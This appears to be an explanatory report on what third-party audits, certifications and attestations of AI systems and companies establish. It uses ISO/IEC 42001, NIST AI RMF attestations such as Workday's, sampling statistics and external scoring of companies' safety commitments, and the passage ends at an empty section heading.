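# What third-party audits of AI systems establish, and whether they change anything without formal certification

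## What an AI audit is and what kinds of conclusion it can support

An AI audit is a systematic examination of evidence about an AI system, or about the organisation that builds or runs it, against criteria written beforehand, leading to a reported conclusion. An auditor may test a model's outputs, read a company's internal records or interview its staff. The audit may cover one piece of software or a whole firm's way of managing risk. The practice borrows heavily from financial auditing, product testing and computer security, which have longer histories and firmer rules.

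Much AI auditing ends without a certificate. Many AI companies say they follow a voluntary framework, a published set of risk-management practices that no law requires them to adopt, and many such frameworks have no certificate. The companies support the claim with self-assessments, consultants' letters or outside reviews. Lawmakers now face the practical question of how far anyone should trust such reviews. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology noted that industry, state legislatures and the federal government had all put forward proposals for outside assessment, and warned that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

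A frontier safety framework is a voluntary set of rules, specific to AI, that a company publishes for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. It typically names capability thresholds, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will apply once a model reaches them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment particularly valuable for models near such a threshold, but acknowledges that few organisations can yet do it rigorously.

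### Who does the examining

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish the vocabulary that professional certifiers use. This vocabulary sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed (ISO/IEC, 2020). In a first-party assessment, the provider assesses its own product or organisation. In a second-party assessment, a customer assesses a supplier. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user.

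ISO/IEC count an outside consultant's work as first-party if the consultant acts on a company's behalf and under its control. Because the distinction depends on control, an auditor whom the company pays can still qualify as a third party. Payment is still a concern, however. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite the Enron and Wirecard scandals to illustrate what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

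Outside auditors usually see much less than a company's own staff, who can see everything but have more reason to judge it favorably. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, describes each form of assessment as trading access against credibility. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of the leading AI models had only the access of an ordinary user at the end of 2025.

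The word "audit" has no settled meaning. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" only for examinations of a system's outputs, and "assurance" for work that also covers how people designed and ran the system. Most standards use "audit" for both, and the wider sense is more convenient here. The disagreement has some practical importance, since Bogen argues that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks.

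### Certification, accreditation and attestation

Certification is a formal statement, from a body independent of the company, that the company meets the requirements of a published standard. Accreditation sits one level up: it is official recognition that the certifier is itself competent and impartial. An attestation, in the sense that accountants give the word, is a practitioner's signed conclusion about a claim, with no certificate scheme behind it. (ISO and the IEC use "attestation" more broadly, so that certification is one variety of it.)

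ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main certifiable standard for AI. It covers an organisation's "AI management system", which means its policies, roles and procedures, not its software. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate under the standard from Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. ISO does not certify organisations itself, and certifiers do not have to be accredited, so a buyer has to check who issued a certificate and whether that certifier is accredited. In July 2025, six months after Anthropic's certification, ISO (2025) added a companion standard for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, on the ground that auditing AI management requires specialised knowledge.

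Certification differs from a one-off letter mostly in what happens afterwards. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), an accreditor's summary of the general rules for certifying management systems, describes a three-year cycle. The certifier begins with a two-stage audit, first checking documents and readiness and then how the arrangements work in practice. It returns for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years and must do a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. The company must correct any major failure to meet a requirement before it gets the certificate. If it later stops meeting the requirements or refuses the visits, the certifier must suspend the certificate and can then withdraw it.

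Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is a real discipline, but it bears on a fairly narrow question. Under the standard, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), the company decides which of its activities the management system covers, sets the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk, and selects its own controls, giving reasons for leaving out any on the standard's reference list. Two certified companies can therefore tolerate very different levels of risk. According to a note in the standard, controls also "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". The scope of a certificate matters just as much. The certificate that Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 covered four named services. AWS reported a first surveillance audit "with no findings" a year later, but customers of other Amazon services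 learn little from either the certificate or the audit.

Some frameworks offer no basis for certification. The standard precedent is ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility. ANSI's *It's crystal clear* (2010) explains that it contains no requirements against which anyone could audit and certify an organisation. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary guidance with no certificate. A company that follows such a document can assess itself or commission an attestation, but it cannot sensibly call itself "self-certified", because a certificate has to come from somebody else. IAF's *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017) rejected the term on behalf of the world's accreditation bodies.

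### From the claim to the conclusion

An audit needs a claim that evidence could contradict. "We tested every model for dangerous capabilities before release" qualifies because a single untested release would refute it, whereas "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test. The conclusion an audit can support also depends on whether the claim is about the past or the future. ISO/IEC use "verification" for confirming a claim about things that have already happened, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about some future use is plausible. An auditor can therefore validate a company's promise about its next model, but not verify it.

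An audit also needs criteria, the written tests against which the auditor judges the evidence. They have to exist before the audit starts, or the auditor can fit them to the evidence. If a framework consists of general advice, someone must first turn it into tests, and a company that does this itself can choose tests it knows it will pass. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define criteria themselves.

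An audit's scope sets which systems, sites, claims and dates it covers, and a conclusion that is correct within that scope can still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and give several examples. An auditor may examine a company's flagship product but not a riskier internal model. Engineers may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so the system in use is no longer the one the auditor examined. Components that are safe individually may be unsafe together. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, open to theft. They write that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

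Auditors of management systems gather evidence from interviews, observation and records. Audits of AI systems can add direct tests of the software. Auditors nearly always examine only a sample, and under the rules that IAS summarises, a certification auditor's report must include a disclaimer saying so. The report also identifies the criteria, scope, dates and any unresolved issues, and ties each failure to a specific requirement and the evidence for it. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. A reader who has only the certificate, or a press release about it, does not see most of this information.

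### How sure the auditor is

Outside certification, accountants have the most developed rules for expressing a conclusion. IAS Plus' *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements* describes ISAE 3000, the international standard for claims other than past financial statements, which provides for two degrees of assurance. The glossary of the *2009 Auditing Handbook* (2009) distinguishes them by the risk that the practitioner signs off on a claim that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level and words the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the company tested each model before release." For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company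 failed to test each model before release."

The two sentences sound alike, and an auditor who has looked at very little can write the negative one in good faith. Neither degree amounts to a guarantee. The degree of assurance also has nothing to do with how well the company did. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. (They propose a four-level scale of their own for AI audits.)

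Accountants also sell agreed-upon procedures engagements, which readers easily mistake for assurance. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the findings without giving an opinion. Such a report might read: "We compared the dates of 20 releases with the dates of the matching test reports. In 17 cases the test report was earlier." The reader has to decide whether 17 out of 20 is good enough and whether these were the right checks to run.

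### Four claims about one company

Suppose a company called Fernhill sells clinics a program that sorts patients' messages by urgency. Fernhill has published a policy of testing each new version before release on messages that doctors have already labelled, and of not releasing any version that misses more than 2 per cent of the urgent ones. People who hear that an auditor has "checked Fernhill's AI safety policy" could take this to mean any of four things.

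The weakest conclusion an audit can support is that a policy exists. The auditor needs the document, its date and some proof that someone with authority approved it, and can check these in an afternoon.

A stronger claim is that Fernhill follows the policy. To support it, the auditor needs release records, test reports with reliable dates, and conversations with the engineers about what happens when a version fails the test the night before a launch. Checking only a sample of releases can miss violations. If Fernhill made 40 releases in a year and skipped the test for 4 of them, an auditor who picks 10 releases at random has a 30 per cent chance of picking none of the 4, and so of reporting a clean record. Reading all 40 files would remove that risk, but not the risk that someone backdated a report.

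Perfect adherence still would not show that the program works, because Fernhill's labelled messages might be old or might come from clinics whose patients write differently from its customers' patients. To support the claim that the system behaves as Fernhill says, an auditor has to run many fresh messages through the version that clinics use. If the auditor tries 300 urgent messages and the program misses 6, the measured miss rate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.7 and 4.3 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 2 per cent, the auditor would need to test about 150 urgent messages with no misses.

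The last claim is that the program reduces harm to patients. A program that misses 2 per cent of urgent messages may be much better than a tired receptionist or worse than an experienced nurse. Staff may also stop reading the messages that the program marks as routine, which would make each miss more harmful. Testing this claim means comparing treatment delays and emergency admissions at clinics with the program and at similar clinics without it. Most of those records belong to the clinics, so an auditor would not see them even with full access to Fernhill's offices.

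An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mainly concerns whether a policy exists and whether people follow it, while tests of a model measure how the model behaves. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments of the leading AI models have so far concentrated on the models and paid comparatively little attention to how the companies run themselves. Drawing conclusions about a system's safety from how its company is run requires assuming that well-run companies produce safer systems. They probably do, on the whole, but Kim and colleagues, whose method examines both process and results, state that they rely on this premise without testing it, and that a proper test would take long studies across many fields.

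### Telling whether an audit changed anything

An audit can be accurate but have no effect. Kim and colleagues define the effectiveness of an assessment method as the extent to which one can establish a causal link between its use and the desired effects. Several kinds of evidence bear on that link, and they vary considerably in strength.

The most direct evidence of an audit's effect is a paper trail. For example, Fernhill's auditor might find that the program does badly on messages in Spanish, and three weeks later Fernhill's engineering log might record new training on Spanish messages and cite the audit. Brundage and colleagues report real cases in which government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in AI models and the developers addressed them before release. Under the rules that IAS summarises, certification auditors are not to suggest solutions, so in their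 audits the trail starts from a finding rather than from advice. A traced change shows that the company responded, but not whether it would have found the problem anyway or whether the repair worked.

A re-audit repeats the same measurement later to check whether the repair worked. If the program missed 18 of 300 urgent messages at the first audit and 9 of 300 a year later, the rate would have halved, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Even a gap too large to attribute to chance could have causes other than the repair. Fernhill may have moved to a better underlying model that year for commercial reasons. If the auditor chose Fernhill because of an unusually bad result, some improvement was likely anyway. Fernhill could also have prepared for the test if it knew the test would be repeated.

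A comparison group helps separate an audit's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. If Fernhill's miss rate fell from 6 to 3 per cent while that of similar companies without an audit fell from 6 to 4, the natural estimate of the audit's effect is one percentage point, not three. But the companies may not be similar enough for this comparison. Those that volunteer for an audit may already have meant to improve, which would make the estimate too high. It could also be too low if unaudited companies improve because they expect to be audited next.

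A randomised trial avoids the problem of companies volunteering for audits by choosing which ones are audited by lottery. With enough companies, the two groups will differ at the outset only by chance, so a later gap too large to be chance is good evidence that the audits caused it. The result may not hold for other auditors, incentives or industries, and it covers only what the researchers measured. A trial that tracked miss rates, for example, would not settle whether patients were better off. A trial also needs many companies. A lottery among two hundred sellers of clinic software could be informative, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so one unusual company could decide the outcome.

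## Attestations that a company follows the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a general guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, for organisations of any size and in any industry. NIST doesn't certify companies against the framework, so a company that wants to convince customers it follows the framework can hire an outside reviewer to attest that it does.

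NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. "Map" means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing for those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them, including whether to release the system. The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which is a short description of a desirable outcome.

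Fernhill, the imaginary company whose program sorts patients' messages by urgency, might apply the framework like this. It puts a named executive in charge of the program's risks (govern). It notices that some clinics have many Spanish-speaking patients (map). It tests how often the program misses urgent messages in Spanish (measure). The results are poor, so it delays the release until engineers improve them (manage).

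Organisations may use all of the framework's subcategories or only some of them, and NIST states that the actions it describes are not a checklist. NIST also publishes a companion Playbook of practical suggestions, and its FAQ says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" of these as they like. This flexibility makes sense in a guide, but it also means that two companies can both truthfully say they follow the framework while having few practices in common.

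NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary*. One of the framework's 19 categories covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, so the revision could delete material that earlier reviewers checked. NIST has also issued a version for generative AI, and in April 2026 it proposed another for critical infrastructure. An attestation of "alignment with NIST" therefore means little unless it names the document and the version.

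When NIST published the framework in 2023, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure improvements in AI systems, to future work. Even a flawless attestation would therefore show only that a company had followed practices whose effects had not been measured when NIST published them.

### Turning an outcome into a test

A reviewer cannot check whether a company has achieved a desired outcome until someone decides what counts as achieving it. NIST's subcategory Measure 2.11, for example, calls for an organisation to evaluate fairness and bias, "as identified in the MAP function", and to document the results. Fernhill could meet a lenient reading of this with a two-page memo for each release. A strict criterion might require Fernhill to test 500 urgent messages in English and 500 in Spanish for every release, with a miss rate in Spanish at most one percentage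 point higher than in English.

Whoever wrote the strict version had to decide which groups to compare, what counts as an error, how large a gap is tolerable and how many messages to test. The number of messages matters because the measured gap varies by chance. If the program misses 2 per cent of urgent messages in both languages, the measured gap would still exceed one percentage point, against Spanish, in about one release in ten. A company could therefore fail this test without any underlying bias, or pass by luck despite a good deal of it.

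Even with a strict criterion, Measure 2.11 covers only the concerns that the organisation identified when it mapped its risks. If Fernhill never recorded that some patients write in Spanish, a reviewer who works from Fernhill's list has no reason to test Spanish. Measure 2.11 also calls only for evaluation and documentation, so a company that measures a serious bias, documents it carefully and releases the product anyway has still done what it describes. Other subcategories deal with responding to risks, but NIST's list of possible responses includes accepting them.

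Under subcategory Manage 2.4, an organisation should have working mechanisms, and people who know their responsibilities, for replacing or deactivating a system that performs in ways inconsistent with its intended use. A lenient reviewer would ask for a written procedure that names an engineer, while a stricter one would ask for unannounced quarterly drills in which the engineer on call switches off the program at every clinic within 30 minutes and all messages go to a human. The main difficulty is deciding what should trigger a shutdown. If Fernhill's procedure calls for one when the program misses more than 10 per cent of urgent messages, and the rate rises to 8 per cent, the engineer can leave the program running and still comply with the procedure.

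NIST does not prescribe an acceptable level of risk. Where no law or industry guideline sets one, it tells organisations to define a reasonable level themselves. The criteria in an attestation therefore come from the company, the reviewer or negotiation between them. A reader who has not seen the criteria cannot tell whether the reviewer relied on documents, such as a memo or a written procedure, or on evidence of practice, such as a review of 1,000 messages or a drill.

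### What a clean sample can show

Once there is a criterion, the reviewer usually checks it on a sample of records. Suppose Fernhill requires a doctor to sign off on every change to the program. A reviewer picks 25 changes at random and finds a signature on each.

If Fernhill skips the signature on a fraction p of its changes, the chance that 25 randomly chosen changes are all signed is (1 − p)^25. That chance is 5 per cent when p is 11.3 per cent, and smaller when p is larger. So the reviewer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 11 per cent. For a clean sample of n items, the upper bound at the same confidence level is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

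| Items checked, with no failures | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

For all but the smallest samples, the upper bound is close to 3 divided by the sample size. A single failure raises it considerably, for example from 11 to about 18 per cent when one signature among 25 is missing. The formula gives too high a bound when the sample makes up a large share of all the records, and a reviewer who reads every file knows the failure rate exactly.

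The calculation applies only if the reviewer chooses at random from a complete list. It no longer applies if Fernhill picks the 25 files. An incomplete list is a problem too, and is harder to notice. An engineer who releases an emergency fix may skip both the doctor's signature and the change log entry, and a reviewer who samples from the log will never see that fix.

Even with a complete list and a random sample, the result covers only the control that the reviewer sampled. A doctor can sign without reading anything, and 25 signatures don't show whether Fernhill tests for bias, protects patients' data or investigates complaints, each of which needs its own sample. Small failure rates also add up across controls. If a safe release depends on 20 independent controls and each works 95 per cent of the time, all 20 will work on only about 36 per cent of releases. A reviewer who sampled 25 records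 for any one of those controls would have a 28 per cent chance of finding no failures.

### Workday's outside review

Workday sells software for managing staff and money, including AI tools for hiring. Workday (2025) announced in June that it had received "independent attestation of alignment" with the NIST framework and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, did the NIST review, and Schellman issued the ISO certificate. Workday stressed that it sought both voluntarily, to give customers confidence in how it develops AI.

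Workday's announcement uses auditing terms loosely. Within a few sentences, Workday calls the two results "accreditations" and "certifications", then uses "attestation" for the NIST review alone. Of the three terms, only "attestation" fits that review. A customer who read the announcement quickly would think Workday held two certificates.

The term "attestation" is broad enough to cover reports that contain findings but no opinion. Sensiba, an accounting firm, sells one such report under the name "AI Agreed-Upon Procedures", and its *AI Accuracy* describes the product as an independent attestation engagement. A customer who hears only that a company has an attestation therefore needs to find out whether the reviewer expressed a conclusion and, if so, with how much assurance.

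Workday's review covered how the company governs AI. The press release refers to its "AI governance program", and Workday wrote in a blog post that Coalfire had evaluated its "AI processes". These descriptions suggest that the review examined how the company makes decisions rather than any particular product. Workday also wrote in the post that the independent parties "agree that Workday is a leader in responsible AI governance". A comparison with a framework could not support that claim on its own, because a reviewer would also have to look at Workday's competitors to call it a leader.

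A buyer can still infer from an outside firm's favourable conclusion that Workday had policies and records to show, and employees who could explain them, which is more than many software companies could manage. But the two evaluations are weaker evidence than Workday suggests on its *Responsible AI Practices* page, which presents them as validating the company's commitment to "the highest standards of responsible AI". A buyer who wants to rely on the NIST review needs Coalfire's report itself, to check the version of the framework, the criteria for each subcategory, the products and dates covered, the sample sizes and any failures. It also matters whether Coalfire examined the arrangements as they stood on one day or watched them operate over several months.

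Workday faces a federal class action alleging that its hiring tools discriminated against applicants over 40, Reworked reported in 2026. Even if the allegation proves true, it would not contradict the attestation, because a company can evaluate and document bias as Measure 2.11 describes and still sell a biased product. An employer worried about age discrimination needs test results for the hiring tool, broken down by age.

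Dayforce, which also sells software for managing staff, took the same route as Workday and announced a certificate and a NIST attestation in February 2026. The company distinguishes the two terms in *Trustworthy AI* (2026) and writes that the important part happens "long before any auditor shows up". An attestation might plausibly change a company this way, because people preparing for a review have to write down who is responsible for what, and they fix some of the gaps they find before the reviewer arrives. But Dayforce is describing itself favorably. Checking its account would require knowing what it did differently after it decided to seek the attestation, and whether its software improved.

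### Compared with a self-assessment

Workday could have assessed itself against the same text. Under NIST's method, an organisation writes a "current profile" of how it manages AI risk and a "target profile" of how it would like to, then plans how to close the gap. Outside reviewers are optional even for testing, since one subcategory accepts internal experts instead, provided they were not front-line developers of the system.

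An outside reviewer is more credible than Fernhill's own staff but sees less, and may use criteria that Fernhill wrote. Publication can matter as much as independence. Suppose Fernhill's staff assessed all 72 subcategories, published the criterion and evidence for each, and admitted to falling short on nine. Suppose a competitor published only a consultant's one-sentence statement that the competitor's practices align with the framework. The consultant is more independent, but a clinic would learn much more from Fernhill. The clinic could see the nine weaknesses, decide whether any matter to its patients, and ask next year whether Fernhill has dealt with them. The best arrangement would be for an outside reviewer to check Fernhill's detailed account and publish any disagreements, but companies have little reason to volunteer for that. One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues, a lawyer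 at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Workday and Dayforce did submit to outside review, and both used the result in their marketing.

### Legal credit for following the framework

Some state laws give companies a legal reason to follow the framework. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids certain practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

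This defence does not require an outside attestation. A company could offer one as evidence of substantial compliance, or it could offer good internal records. Either way, a court would still have to decide what "substantially" means for a text with no pass mark. Because the defence refers to the latest version of the framework, a company's position can also change when NIST revises it.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a similar defence to companies that found and corrected a violation while following the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the act in 2025, so a company would need to check the current statute before relying on that defence.

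### Accountants and an insurer combine their reviews

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a joint product intended to cover more than governance. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of two existing reviews, aimed at AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. SOC 2 is the accountants' established report on a service company's controls, such as those that protect customers' data, and AIUC-1 is a newer standard written specifically for AI agents. The two organisations call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), but this is best read as a sales claim because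 both have a stake in the product's success.

Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense on paper because SOC 2 was not designed for the risks specific to agents, while AIUC-1 covers how agents behave, which is hard to judge without testing them. Periodic tests would be a real improvement over a one-off governance review because engineers can change an agent soon after the review ends. How much the tests add depends on who sets the pass mark, whether the test tasks resemble the buyer's own, and what happens to a company's status when its agent fails.

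When AIUC came out of stealth in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, presented it mainly as a seller of insurance for AI agents. Unusually, it also developed the AIUC-1 standard and accredits the auditors who use it, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers can get their accreditation from a separate national body. An insurer that pays for accidents has a good reason to want strict audits, since lenient ones will cost it money. That reason is weaker if other insurers carry most of the risk, or if AIUC earns more from a growing number of certified companies than it loses on claims. The early years of the market will probably not show which incentive is stronger, because large claims may take time to appear.

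Most of the praise for AIUC-1 so far comes from firms that sell audits against it. Schellman, which certified Workday, called AIUC-1 "the reference standard for AI agents" when announcing that Schellman had become the first authorised auditor. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, points out that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have a head start because many of the controls overlap. The overlap saves the client money, but it also means that some of the same evidence may have been checked twice, so the second certificate adds less than a buyer might assume.

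The SOC part of the package also has problems. The Journal of Accountancy has reported accountants' warnings that promising "fast and easy" reports and selling them in high volume may reduce quality and objectivity. The AICPA has responded in part through peer review, in which accountants inspect one another's work. The journal also reported that the AICPA's Peer Review Board issued guidance on the risks in SOC 2 engagements. In February 2026, the AICPA announced that its standards board would seek comments on revisions to the general rules for attestations, partly to deal with emerging kinds of assurance (AICPA, 2026).

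Reviewers who handle many clients are more likely to use templates. If software collects the same screenshots from every client and the reviewer adds the same paragraphs, a report can look thorough even though nobody thought about the particular company. Accountants deliberately use standard phrases in the opinion, so identical wording there is no cause for suspicion. The description of the system and the list of tests deserve a close reading. A description that would fit any software company, or a reviewer whose reports never contain an exception, suggests that the work was shallow.

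### Whether these reviews change AI systems

No study has linked an attestation against the NIST framework to a change in how an AI system behaves. The closest evidence comes from trials of more demanding reviews.

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a prototype assessment in 2026 that covers both how people made a system and how well it works. The reviewer interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people affected by the system, and collects data, code and test results. A grid describes four levels of quality for each part of the work, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome. These descriptions supply the written criteria that the NIST framework lacks. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The reviewer gives the lowest only when they did not get enough access to judge, so a company cannot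 refuse to cooperate and still receive a vaguely positive letter.

The researchers tried the method on two systems. They interviewed four people at a large private firm about a tool for tagging business documents, and seven at a public agency about a tool to help allocate housing assistance. The interviews found problems that a review of policies could easily have missed. The document tool came out of pressure from management to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. Its developers had not properly consulted its intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know how it affected applicants but had no way to find out.

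However, the pilots could show very little about whether reviews improve AI systems. The firm had already abandoned the document tool, so no recommendation could have helped it. The housing tool was still in testing, and the paper reports no later changes to it. Although the method covers outcomes, the trials consisted of interviews. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance figures or documentation, or speak to anyone who had applied for housing. Six outside experts thought the method would be useful, but they judged it from a ten-minute presentation and had not used it. PwC, which sells assurance, and NIST each provided part of the funding.

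Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of this and describe a trial that would settle the matter. It would assign the method to organisations at random, help them carry out the recommendations, and compare their systems over several years with those of organisations that did something else. They also warn that companies might use such reviews just to appear compliant, and suggest publishing the reports regularly as one way to discourage this.

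Singapore started instead with tests of working products. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that deciding what to test was a large part of the job, that suitable test data rarely existed beforehand, and that testers often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answers. These lessons are useful for turning a general framework into criteria. The organisers wanted to learn how to test such applications and had no comparison group of untested ones, so the pilot cannot show whether testing improved the products.

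## Outside scoring of AI companies' published safety commitments

Anyone can grade a company from its public documents by listing what it has promised, reading what it has published since, and judging how well the two match. Unlike an attestation, which the company has to agree to and usually pays for, this requires no permission or money from the company.

Graders usually begin by splitting each promise into indicators, which are narrow questions with clear answers. They collect the company's policies, technical reports and model cards (short documents that describe a model's uses, limits and test results), and score each indicator against written criteria. Ideally, two people score separately and compare their answers. Some graders also send the company a draft so it can point out documents the graders missed or publish new ones.

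Suppose Fernhill publicly pledges to "test thoroughly and respect patients' privacy". A grader might ask whether Fernhill has published test results for the current version of its program, and whether it states how long it keeps patients' messages. The grader finds no test results and gives a zero on the first question. When Fernhill sees the draft, it posts the results on its website and gets the point, which raises its score without changing the program.

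### The 2023 White House commitments

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models (deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses), protecting the models' weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can do. The White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

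Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using wording from the commitments. Each company received one point or none on each indicator. They used only documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements by discussion.

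The two scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of the answers, though two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children", but the text doesn't define what counts. Meta got the point for working with child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

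The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results. Palantir received all three available points by default because it doesn't build frontier models, and including those points in only one of the averages would exactly account for the difference. Default points also affected the highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated images and sound, because half of the companies built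 no models that produce either. Palantir received half of its 14 points for commitments that did not apply to it.

These scores cannot show whether signing the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent, but the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Testing this would require scores from before July 2023.

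### Why a zero may mean silence

In their commitment on model weights, the companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program", a way to notice employees who might steal or leak a model. They said it would match the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues scored each company only on whether it has such a programme for its models or AI services. They left out "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, presumably because an outsider could judge neither.

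Only Anthropic earned this point from its own documents, because its safety policy mentions an insider risk programme. Palantir got the point by default, and the other 14 companies scored zero. The researchers found nothing relevant for some of them, such as Adobe. Nvidia and Salesforce offer this kind of protection to customers but had not clearly stated that they use it for their own AI. Both companies very likely have an insider risk programme, though it might not cover their models.

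A zero can be weak evidence that a company lacks a practice. Suppose that 80 out of 100 companies have an insider threat programme, but only one in ten of those 80 says so publicly. Graders would then give 8 companies a point and 92 a zero, even though 72 of those 92 have a programme. A zero would therefore raise the chance that a given company has no programme only from 20 to about 22 per cent.

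Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. Publishing nothing about the other seven is therefore not a breach, but publishing nothing about safety tests comes much closer to one. Only five of the 16 companies got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Microsoft and Nvidia missed it because their published evaluations did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The commitments did allow companies to withhold results that would be irresponsible to disclose. They also covered only models more powerful than those that existed when the companies signed. The researchers scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, and some of those models may not have qualified.

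### Grading the text of a safety framework

Companies make more detailed promises in their frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces risks, and assigns responsibility. One criterion is that the framework states the most risk the company will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from a biological weapon or an amount of economic damage from a cyberattack.

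The scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk it would accept, and most used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. A framework that combined the best existing text on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

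Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies had written, not whether they did it. A company can therefore score low while keeping the few promises it makes, or score high and ignore its own document. The researchers note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. They also could not judge whether the promised practices were any good, so a company can earn points for setting a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

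The two kinds of grade can move in opposite directions. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. In August 2025, xAI published a final version without these thresholds, which made the framework worse but easier to follow.

The graders did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, write its framework. G42 came third. The graders disclosed this connection and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42. They graded the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded a February 2026 revision, so its score does not describe the current text.

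### Three years of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

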